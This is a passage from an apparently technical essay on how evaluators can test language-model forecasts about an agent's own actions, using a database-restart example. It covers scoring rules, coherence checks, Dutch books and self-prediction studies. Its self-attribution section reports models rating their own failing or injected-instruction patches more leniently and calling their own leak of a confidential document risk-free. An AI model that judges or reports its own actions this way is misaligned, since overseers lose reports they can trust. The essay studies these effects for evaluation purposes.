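ru + (1 − r²)/2

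which is highest when r = u. It is then (1 + u²)/2, which increases with u, so the agent still wants the action with the highest payoff. If the payoff is simply 1 when the service stays up and 0 when it doesn't, the chance of winning equals half of one plus the expected payoff minus the expected Brier loss. This again combines a utility score with a proper score, but the evaluator doesn't need to know the gap between the actions, because the question is about the payoff itself.

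Expected regret also works. Regret is the best payoff available in hindsight minus the payoff of the chosen action. The best payoff doesn't depend on what the agent chose, so ranking actions from lowest to highest expected regret gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected payoff.

Asking an agent for the probability that its choice was the best one often doesn't work, because scoring the answer can change the choice. Suppose an agent gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20 to three causes of the trouble: stuck connections, a full disk and something else. Restarting is worth 1 if the connections are stuck, clearing the disk is worth 1 if it is full, and both are otherwise worth 0. Paging the engineer is worth 0.4 whatever the cause, so it is the best choice only if the cause is something else. The agent should restart, which has the highest expected value, 0.42.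 But if it must also forecast whether its choice was the best, the expected Brier loss is 0.24 if it restarts and 0.16 if it pages the engineer. If the action's value and the Brier score count equally, the agent pages the engineer.

A fixed bonus for restarting can't repair this. When the probability of stuck connections is 0.4, restarting and paging are equally good however the other 0.6 is divided (as long as a full disk isn't the most likely cause), so the reward for the stated belief must be equal after either action too. After a restart, the agent's answer is always 0.4. After paging, its answer should range from 0.2 to 0.6 depending on that division, and any rule that makes an honest answer strictly best also makes the reward curve upwards over that range. The reward after a restart follows a straight line, so the two rewards can't be equal across the whole range. Pęski and Stewart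 prove that in a broad class of problems, an experimenter can reward only questions that rank the actions as the payoff does, after rescaling, or that don't depend on the choice at all.

Their theory assumes that the experimenter eventually learns what every action would have earned. But in the hour after the database agent orders a restart, an evaluator sees only what the restart earned. The evaluator can therefore use a single run to reward the agent's expected payoff, but not its expected regret.

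### Training on the score and only measuring with it

Training a model on the consequences of its forecasts creates these incentives directly, but Hudson lists other routes. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Developers or market competition might keep the models that score well. A model trained only on past events might also keep optimizing for a good score when it has information that it can influence the outcome. Hudson's experiments don't test this last route, and it is an open question how likely it is for current language models.

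If an evaluator only measures a model and keeps its forecasts from whoever chooses the action, the forecasts can't influence the choice. Boeken and colleagues show that an ordinary proper score then works for every branch that has some chance of happening. What remains is selective observation. Take one model that gives the correct risks of 0.10 and 0.60, and another that answers 0.10 for both because it doesn't think the restart matters:

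| Share of runs with a restart | Expected loss, correct model | Expected loss, model that answers 0.10 twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.120 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 | 0.0915 | 0.0940 |
| 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The more often the agent restarts the database, the fewer runs test the model's forecast for inaction. The evaluator should therefore report how many runs each forecast's score is based on.

Even with many runs in each branch, the scores may be weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are for the branch that didn't happen. In the hidden-fault case, a model could be right about the 0.17 risk for the databases that the agent leaves alone and still be wrong about the 0.73 risk that the restarted databases would have had without a restart. To test the second forecast, the evaluator has to block some of the agent's chosen restarts or run both branches from the same saved state.

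## Checking the separate answers against each other

Both of those methods need access to the system and time to run it. With less effort, and before any outcome is known, the evaluator can check whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them.

### The probability of acting that three answers imply

Suppose a model puts the risk of an outage at 0.20 overall, at 0.10 in the cases with a restart and at 0.60 in the cases without one. By the law of total probability, the event probability is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs:

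P(Y) = P(A) × P(Y|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(Y|not A)

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = (P(Y) − P(Y|not A)) / (P(Y|A) − P(Y|not A))

= (0.20 − 0.60) / (0.10 − 0.60) = 0.8

Nobody asked the model how often the agent restarts the database, but its three answers fit together only if the probability is 0.8.

If the model instead puts the overall risk at 0.05 and keeps the same conditional probabilities, the formula gives a probability of acting of 1.1. This is impossible, because a weighted average of 0.10 and 0.60 can't be lower than 0.10. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, and the evaluator can tell before the hour is over.

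The implied probability of a restart is precise only if restarting changes the probability of Y a lot. An error of 0.01 in P(Y) shifts the implied probability by 0.01 divided by the gap between the two conditional probabilities. In the database case, the shift is 0.02. If the conditional probabilities were 0.20 with a restart and 0.22 without one, the shift would be 0.5, so rounding P(Y) from 0.21 to 0.20 would move the implied probability from 0.5 to 1.

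A fourth question, about how likely the agent is to restart the database, makes the check stricter. If the model answers 0.5, its estimate of the overall risk should be 0.35, so an estimate of 0.20 is inconsistent even though it lies between 0.10 and 0.60.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a model is right about the database. The three models that answered 0.20 at the start all pass, although they give different answers about what a restart does. For two of them, the implied probability of acting is 0.8. The third puts the risk at 0.20 with or without a restart, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and any probability of acting is consistent with its answers.

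### A sound model that fails the check

The formula needs conditional probabilities. If the evaluator instead asked what would happen if an operator forced or blocked a restart, the answers are interventional probabilities. These may not average to P(Y) if the agent responds to something that also affects the outcome, as in the hidden fault example.

In a hypothetical database, half of all alerts come from a fault. A restart cuts the outage risk from 0.8 to 0.2 if there is a fault, but raises it from 0.1 to 0.6 if there isn't. The agent reads the logs and restarts the database only when there is a fault.

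| | Fault | No fault | All alerts, if an operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| No restart | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The agent always takes the better course, so P(Y) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is lower than both interventional probabilities. With the three correct numbers, the formula gives (0.15 − 0.45) / (0.40 − 0.45) = 6. A model that gave all three correctly would therefore fail the check by far more than the model that answered 0.05. With the conditional probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.5, which is how often the agent restarts the database.

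A weaker check holds for interventional probabilities, provided a forced restart works the same way as a chosen one. Any outage that happens would also have happened if an operator had forced the same action the agent chose, so P(Y) can't exceed the sum of the two interventional probabilities. The same reasoning about runs without an outage shows that P(Y) is at least that sum minus 1. If the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60, P(Y) can be anything from 0 to 0.70. An overall risk of 0.05 is therefore possible, since the agent might avoid restarting in exactly those runs where a restart would cause an outage.

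The evaluator can recover a strict check by also asking about the fault. If a model gives the probability of a fault and the outage risk in each of the four cells, its answer for a forced restart has to equal 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ran this check on seven current models, using tables of battery tests in which the production line influenced both the charging method and the result. With ten comparisons per model, only two answers clearly failed. For one table, DeepSeek V4-Pro put the chance that a battery would keep its capacity under forced slow charging at 0.6735, which is the plain rate among slowly charged batteries. The right answer was 0.605, as DeepSeek's other answers implied. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models had answered an interventional question with a conditional probability. The test was easy because the tables gave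 every count and the models only had to calculate.

### Betting against the model

Coherence failures come in different sizes, and a Dutch book gives a way to measure them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Treat the model's probabilities as prices for bets that pay 1 if there is an outage, and refund a conditional bet if its condition fails, as the conditional markets did. Against the model that answered 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, a bettor can make these trades:

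| Trade | Agent restarts | Agent does not restart |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a bet on an outage at 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sell a bet on an outage given a restart at 0.10 | +0.10 | Refunded |
| Sell a bet on an outage given no restart at 0.60 | Refunded | +0.60 |
| Profit | +0.05 | +0.55 |

If an outage happens, the bettor collects 1 on the first bet and pays 1 on whichever conditional bet still stands, so the profit is the same whether or not there is an outage. A similar scheme works against the model that answered 0.20 overall and gave a restart a probability of 0.5. The same three trades lose 0.10 after a restart and gain 0.40 otherwise. Adding half a bet on the restart turns this into a sure profit of 0.15, the difference between the 0.20 the model stated and the 0.35 it should have stated.

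De Finetti's theorem says that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that guarantees a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by using a linear program to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one example, a model put the chance of a small fall in a share price at 0.4000, a small rise at 0.3833, and either of the two at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so buying a third of a unit of each of those bets and selling a third of a unit of the combined bet earns 0.011 for certain. The profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence, because moving each of them by 0.011 could make them consistent.

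Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about 100 stock-date pairs. The models received the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events the next day, with a separate session for each event. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making a set of the Mistral model's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

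The Brier scores of the same models lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Accuracy therefore hardly varied even though incoherence varied roughly a hundredfold, probably because next-day returns are so hard to predict that no model could do much better than the rest. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated the models much more clearly, with 101 of the 105 possible pairs differing significantly in coherence and 32 in Brier score.

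The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Including questions that linked two stocks or several days increased incoherence, even when the total number of questions stayed the same. Most of the irrelevant remarks added to the prompts also increased it. Mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent had a significant effect, and the largest effects came from the requester's optimism about the stock and from an uninformed guess of 70 percent. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. One possible reason is that a stray 70 pulls the answers for an event and its opposite in the same direction, so that they no longer add up to 1. An outage alert also contains many stray percentages, such as disk and memory use.

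### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier used guaranteed profits to test models on questions from prediction markets and news articles. They wrote ten separate checks, such as whether an event and its opposite add up to 1. One is the total-probability check from the start of this section. Another, the conditional check, requires that

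P(A) × P(Y|A) = P(A and Y)

For the database, the probability of a restart followed by an outage should be 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. This check is practical because an evaluator can answer yes or no to "the agent restarts the database and there is an outage" after every run, but can't resolve a question conditional on a restart if the agent doesn't restart the database.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the conditional check on 41 percent of the market questions and 66 percent of the news questions. It failed the total-probability check on 47 percent of the market questions and 45 percent of the news questions. The model failed a check if its answers were at least as incoherent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

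Forecasters that did badly on the conditional check also tended to have bad Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the total-probability check, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11, though a second way of measuring the violations gave 0.77 and 0.06. These figures come from a small group of forecasters, and stronger models are often both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't justify using the implied probability of acting as a stand-in for accuracy.

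Making a model more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, a model can pass the total-probability check by answering 0.5 to every question. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

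### Separate sessions or one prompt

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it.

A model that can see its first three answers can calculate the fourth. If it has written 0.8, 0.10 and 0.60, then 0.20 follows by arithmetic, and the evaluator doesn't learn what the model would have said if asked only about the outage. Asking each question in a separate session prevents this. If the answers still agree, they probably come from a fairly stable estimate of the situation. Separate sessions are also closer to ordinary use, where an operator may ask a single question. An evaluator who needs a usable set of forecasts, however, has good reason to ask for them together.

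Answers from separate sessions can disagree merely because the questions were worded differently. To measure this effect, Potash asked some of its questions in three wordings. It gave models records from which to infer something, such as which of three faults a pump had, and asked separately for the probability of each fault, of a breakdown given each fault, and of a breakdown overall. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from those implied by their other answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger discrepancies, equal in size on average. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce them, while Gemini's largely persisted under all three, so asking again wouldn't help.

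Rewording a question also reveals variation that repeating it misses. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, and averaging the five answers made its answers only slightly more coherent.

In every model that Potash tested, larger discrepancies came with larger errors, so an evaluator can use them to find answers that need a closer look, but not to tell which answer to correct. When Gemini's answers differed widely, the overall risk calculated from its separate answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in 64 percent of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer was usually closer. Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent.

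The wording of the conditional questions matters too. Potash asked the models to suppose they had learned a fact from a completely reliable check, which makes the fact evidence. An evaluator who wants to use the total-probability formula can word the questions the same way: "Suppose you learn from a reliable record that the agent restarted the database."

### Can an agent have a probability for its own choice?

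The models in these studies gave probabilities for shares, pumps and elections, whereas the implied 0.8 is a model's probability that it will itself do something. Some philosophers hold that an agent can't rationally assign a probability to its own action while it is still deciding whether to take it.

Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives an example in which you will have either red or white wine with dinner tonight. You may have a probability for red now, but on the view that deliberation crowds out prediction, you have to give it up once you start choosing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this view. Levi states it cautiously in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, saying that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation, and that having them is contradictory only under further assumptions.

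One argument for the thesis is that bets can't reliably measure how likely you think your own choices are. The price at which you would bet on rain shows how likely you think rain is. But if you are about to choose the wine, you can bet on red at nearly any price, then order red and win. Scoring forecasts has the same problem, because an agent rewarded for correctly predicting whether it will restart a database can answer 1 and then restart it.

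Joyce replies that this is a problem with using bets to measure belief, not with the belief. He agrees that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying those acts, but thinks that an account of free agency needs such beliefs. Hájek rejects the thesis and lists several uses for probabilities for one's own acts. An agent without a P(A) also couldn't use the usual definition of P(Y|A), which divides by P(A). According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, much of the dispute is about words, and Joyce accepts a principle that amounts to the thesis under another name.

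The evaluator can mostly avoid the problem by asking in a separate session, where a model that reads the alert and estimates how often an agent like itself would restart the database only has to predict, not decide. If she asks the agent in the middle of its work, "0.95" may state what it intends to do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a broader claim, that even an outsider with full information can't always predict a free agent's choice. The evaluator only needs to know how often the agent restarts the database, which she can measure by running it repeatedly.

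### How well models predict themselves

A model may not know the answer even if the question makes sense. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33 to 49 percent. A model also predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same facts about it. For instance, Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama 70B's replies. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence that models have access to information about themselves that others lack. The advantage didn't extend to harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model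 would write.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models that had no special training for the task, without asking them to describe themselves. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, a model has to anticipate what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to choose again, but at best about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase on both sets of multiple-choice questions that the other explanations Ackerman tested couldn't account for.

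*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) includes the task closest to the database question. Naphade and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas with two options and recorded how likely each option was after the model had reasoned at length. The same model then predicted those probabilities without reasoning. On average across all their tasks, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it. On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers were. That second result need not involve self-knowledge, since being asked to predict may lead a model to consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues suggest this explanation for what they saw inside another model.

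The largest study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. It measured how often they did things like giving in to pushback or breaking a policy across nine evaluations, and asked them to predict these rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the models were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when a model's rates were compared with the average of what other models predicted about themselves. The models seem to have a rough idea of how AI assistants behave and to apply it to themselves. The three frontier models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior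 than the smaller ones.

Asking about "you" did change the answers in one respect. When models had only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its answers to the kind of question used in training, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model had partly learned to describe how it behaved before the fine-tuning. Self-consistent forecasts involve the same problem, except that there publishing the forecast changes the outcome.

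The studies' findings may conflict less than they appear to. Binder and Naphade mostly asked about the response to a single prompt, which a model could work out from the prompt itself, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts. Asking for the probability of a restart after one particular alert is more like asking about a single prompt, but the agent may take many steps before it decides, and Binder's models failed at predictions about long outputs. A model's stated P(A) is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do, particularly if restarting looks reckless and the model has a reason to understate the probability.

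An evaluator can still learn from the model's stated probability of acting by comparing it with the implied probability and the measured rate. Suppose a model gives an outage a probability of 0.20 overall, 0.10 if it restarts the database and 0.60 if it doesn't. It also says it would restart the database with probability 0.50, but the agent does so in 80 of 100 runs. The four answers are incoherent because the first three imply a restart probability of 0.80. The stated 0.50 is the one to distrust, since the model's outage forecasts fit the agent's behavior better.

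## Testing whether a model represents its own action as a cause

A model can predict how often it restarts a database, and give the correct outage risk for each branch, without representing the restart as its own act. Before crediting a model with a self-causal belief, an evaluator needs evidence on three points:

- *The model identifies its own act.* If the log shows a restart by a watchdog program at 14:20 and one by the agent at 14:40, the model attributes the second to itself.
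- *It expects the outcome to depend on that act.* Its outage forecast is lower if its command goes through than if it doesn't.
- *It does not treat the act as news about the situation.* Issuing the command doesn't make it more confident that the database already had a fault.

A model may satisfy any of these without the others. It could recognise its own restart and consider it useless, or expect the restart to help and also take it as a sign that something was badly wrong. (Asking how likely the agent is to succeed at its task won't separate them, since success also depends on how hard the task is.)

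The last point doesn't hold for an agent that has lost its early notes, as can happen when it works for hours. If the agent then reads in a summary that it restarted the database at noon, it can reasonably infer that the logs looked bad at noon, because it made that choice using information it no longer has. The evaluator should therefore ask right after the action, while the model still has all the information it based the choice on.

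### Reading one's own output as evidence

A language model receives its own words in the same form as everyone else's. When it writes a command, the command becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can mislead any model that learns to predict sequences and then acts by following its own predictions.

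In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In every record, the opened box contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

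The same thing can happen with the database. Suppose a model learns from transcripts of administrators who could see on a dashboard whether there was a memory leak, but the transcripts leave the dashboard out. The risks and frequencies are those of the hidden-fault example, so half of all alerts come from a leak, and the administrators restarted the database in 90 percent of cases with a leak and 10 percent of cases without one. The model now handles an alert with no dashboard and, following the overall frequency in the transcripts, restarts the database with probability 0.5. Suppose it does restart. If it treats the restart as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

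P(leak | restart) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If it treats the restart as an intervention, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 drop out, because its command didn't depend on whether there was a leak, and the probability stays at 0.5. The two treatments still disagree after the hour has passed without an outage:

| | Restart treated as evidence | Restart treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
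| Probability of a leak before the restart | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a leak after the restart | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Forecast of an outage | 0.365 | 0.225 |
| Probability of a leak once the service has stayed up | 0.85 | 0.39 |

An hour without an outage is evidence against a leak, so the correct estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.39. The deluded model estimates 0.85, entirely because it treats its own command as evidence of a leak. Ortega and colleagues write that one can learn only from the effects of one's actions.

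The error also compounds with each decision. Suppose the model must next decide whether to restart a second server, which would have the same leak. Its first restart has already raised its probability of a leak to 0.9, so it restarts the second server with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After both restarts it puts the probability of a leak at nearly 0.99, although it has observed nothing about either server. If it had randomly chosen to wait first, it would have become just as confident that there was no leak.

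A model can avoid this delusion by treating its own outputs as interventions and everything else as evidence, but it has to know the causal structure to do this. If restarts sometimes corrupted an index, a restart would make a fault more likely, and a model that left its estimate unchanged would be wrong. The delusion also disappears if the model can see what the experts saw. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training signals can teach a model to treat its actions as either interventions or evidence, so researchers have to test how a particular language model treats its own commands.

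### Connecting and disconnecting the action

One test varies whether the model's command has any effect. The evaluator runs the original database case in two versions. In the connected version, the restart command works. In the disconnected version, the model sees a notice that the command still writes a line to the log but no longer reaches the database. After issuing the command, a model with a self-causal belief should give an outage probability of 0.10 in the connected version and 0.60 in the disconnected one. It should also stop issuing the command once it has no effect, provided that issuing it has some drawback.

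As a control, the evaluator gives other copies of the model an equally worrying notice about something irrelevant, such as a broken restart command for an unused test database. If the outage forecast rises as much as it does after the notice about the real command, the model is reacting to bad news in general. If neither the forecast nor the model's choice changes when the real command loses its effect, that counts against the model believing that its own action affects the outcome.

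A model could pass this test by associating the word "disabled" with failure. A harder version therefore swaps the commands' effects, so that "restart" only clears a cache and "clear-cache" restarts the database. The model then has to work out what each command does.

The theory behind this test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

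The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice instead reversed the mouse's direction three quarters of the time, the probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew this would choose left.

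Kenton and colleagues then cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything it affects. If the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, moving the cheese should no longer change the choice. A mouse that still turned towards the cheese would be acting on reflex. The evaluator can add the same step to the database test by disconnecting the restart command and then telling the model that outages have become more expensive. If the model now issues more restart commands, it is reacting to the alarming situation, regardless of what the commands achieve.

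Under strong assumptions, such experiments reveal which variables in a system are decisions and what each decision is for. Every agent must choose the best available option after every change and always break ties the same way. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way. A language model that restarts the database in 80 percent of identical runs violates the first assumption, so an evaluator has to compare how often it restarts in each version.

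The agent must also know about the change before it chooses. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy produced by reinforcement learning usually doesn't count as an agent by their definition, because it can't adapt once training has ended. The training process and the policy together do count. A language model's weights are also fixed during use, but it can respond to a notice in its prompt or to the results of its earlier commands. If the evaluator disconnects the command secretly, she can't judge from the model's first forecast whether it would take the change into account.

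A model can be right to keep the same choice when the effect of its action changes. If a restart became less effective and left a risk of 0.30 instead of 0.10, restarting would still be much better than waiting. The model's forecast should still change, so the evaluator needs to record both the forecast and the choice.

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) ran a disconnection experiment, though on a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters and no language. The network predicted four fluctuating signals while its own output altered one of them. In the control, random noise with the same average, spread and persistence replaced the output. After Ye cut the connection, the acting network recovered to 74.8 percent of its earlier accuracy and the control to 57.2 percent.

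Ye also found that a network can allow for its action in its predictions without keeping a readable record of having acted. Even after training that pushed the network to keep such a record, a simple classifier reading its internal state detected only 12.3 percent of the moments shortly after an action. Current actions were much easier to read from the internal state. In a separate experiment, Ye trained networks to encode whether they were currently acting, then removed the training signal. Classification accuracy stayed at 94.9 percent when the action affected what the network had to predict, but fell to 53.9 percent, close to guessing, when it didn't. These results don't carry over directly to language models, but they suggest that a model could pass the disconnection test on its forecasts and still fail to identify the act as its own.

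### How much a policy reveals about the effects of actions

The disconnection test shows whether a model responds to a change in what its action does. Related theorems establish when an observer can work out, from choices alone, how likely each action is to have each effect.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. When the agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) is small, the errors in that model grow in proportion to the regret. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program forecasts outages but can't prevent them. It therefore doesn't bear on whether a model represents its own action as a cause.

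Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent to change its environment. Their agent pursues goals with up to n steps and achieves each with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate. If an action leads to a certain result with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

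The observer gets this information by offering the agent a choice of two goals and watching which one it pursues. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. Suppose a restart keeps the service up with probability 0.90. The agent may aim for exactly 8 successes in 10 restarts or exactly 9, and its first action shows which it has picked. A competent agent aims for nine, which has a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.19 for eight. It also chooses nine over ten, which has a probability of 0.35. From these two choices, the observer estimates the restart's success rate as 9.5/11, or 0.86.

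Lu and colleagues' version also has a tighter error bound:

(1 / (2(n + 1))) × (1 / (1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) × P(1 − P)

With P at 0.90 and δ at 0.1, the two bounds are:

| Longest goal | Bound from Richens and colleagues | Bound from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.141 | 0.063 |
| 101 steps | 0.045 | 0.017 |

Both results assume that the environment has finitely many states, its rules stay fixed and every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random, but a language-model agent sees only some of the logs and chooses partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these last two assumptions, but finds that random choices make the estimates worse.

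Real agents also handle some goals better than others. Lu and colleagues prove that if an imperfect agent decides by the current state alone, its failure rate can't be kept under any fixed bound below 100 percent for goals of every length. They therefore certify one pair of action and result at a time. Outside the certified pairs, any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the real environment. Their procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so an evaluator has to know how often restarts work before she can certify that the agent's behaviour reflects that probability. Richens and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

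Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy places no limits on what the outcome probabilities could be, even if the agent is optimal. An agent that only decides whether to restart the database now would act the same whether the risks of its two options were 0.10 and 0.60 or 0.59 and 0.60. An evaluator therefore needs long tasks with choices between goals to infer the probabilities, because watching the agent handle ordinary alerts isn't enough.

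These theorems concern only whether the outcome depends on the action. Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and that the result supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also offer a variant that comes closer to testing belief. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, even if that model is wrong, the same procedure recovers it. But this assumes that the agent has such a model, which is part of what the evaluator wants to find out. In both versions, the action is only a label for a move, and the agent needn't represent itself as making it.

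### Changing the actor and keeping the act

Another test keeps the restart the same and varies who performed it. It uses the version with the memory leak, and the model never sees the logs or the dashboard:

| Who restarted the database | Correct probability of a leak | Correct outage forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who had read the logs | 0.90 | 0.365 |
| A script that runs on a fixed schedule | 0.50 | 0.225 |
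| The model itself | 0.50 | 0.225 |

The colleague's restart is evidence about the database, unlike the model's own, because the colleague may know something the model doesn't. The script serves as the control because it performs the same restart without drawing on anyone's knowledge. If the model gives a probability of 0.365 after its own restart and 0.225 after the script's, it is treating its own command as if an expert had issued it, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. If it gives the same probability in all three cases, it isn't taking account of who acted.

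*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models tend to rate the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own. Ten models rated how risky or correct various actions were, from computer code to the handling of emails. In some versions the user presented the action in a new conversation. In others the action appeared in the model's own previous reply, or the model produced it and rated it in a single reply.

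Khullar and colleagues checked the ratings of code patches by running tests on each one. In a new conversation, a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the patch was in the model's previous reply and 89 percent when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Ratings rose most for patches that didn't work. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself.

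Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, typically changing its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and it often vanished when another model's code replaced its own. This rules out the wording of the question alone as the reason models are more lenient. But some bias remained in the risky computer tasks, which no tested model had produced.

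The bias bears on whether a model identifies its own act, since something about having produced the action changes the rating. It may also be a form of self-delusion, in that a model that predicts its own actions will be sensible could treat having acted as evidence that the action was safe. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this, and a simpler tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would also fit their results.

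None of the ratings show whether a model expects an outcome to depend on its action, because nobody asked what would have happened without it. An evaluator can test this by asking for forecasts with and without the action, both when the model acts and when a script does. Suppose that in the original database case, the model's forecasts for a script are 0.10 with a restart and 0.60 without one, and its forecasts for itself are 0.05 and 0.55. The restart has the same effect of −0.50 for both actors, so the model is only more optimistic when it is in charge. If its forecasts for itself are instead 0.05 and 0.60, the effect is −0.55, so it expects its own restarts to work better than identical restarts by a script.

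### Forcing the act

The evaluator can set the model's action by prefilling, which means writing a command into the model's own turn and letting the model continue from there. The evaluator inserts a restart in half the runs and a decision to wait in the other half, then asks the model how likely it is that there was a leak before the alert and how likely an outage is in the next hour.

If the model hasn't seen the logs, it should put the probability of a leak at 0.50 after either command. Its outage forecast should be 0.225 after the restart and 0.45 after waiting. A model that puts the leak at 0.90 after one command and 0.10 after the other is treating its action as evidence about whether there is a leak. If the outage forecast is the same after both commands, the model doesn't expect its action to affect the outage. Either result is evidence against the model representing its own action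 as a cause.

Inserted text can itself affect the answers, so the control is to insert a command that the same model chose in an earlier, otherwise identical run. If the answers after this replay match those after a free choice, the insertion itself did not affect them. The prompt should also say that a coin flip selected the command. Otherwise, a model that notices the insertion could reasonably suspect that somebody with access to the logs was responsible for it.

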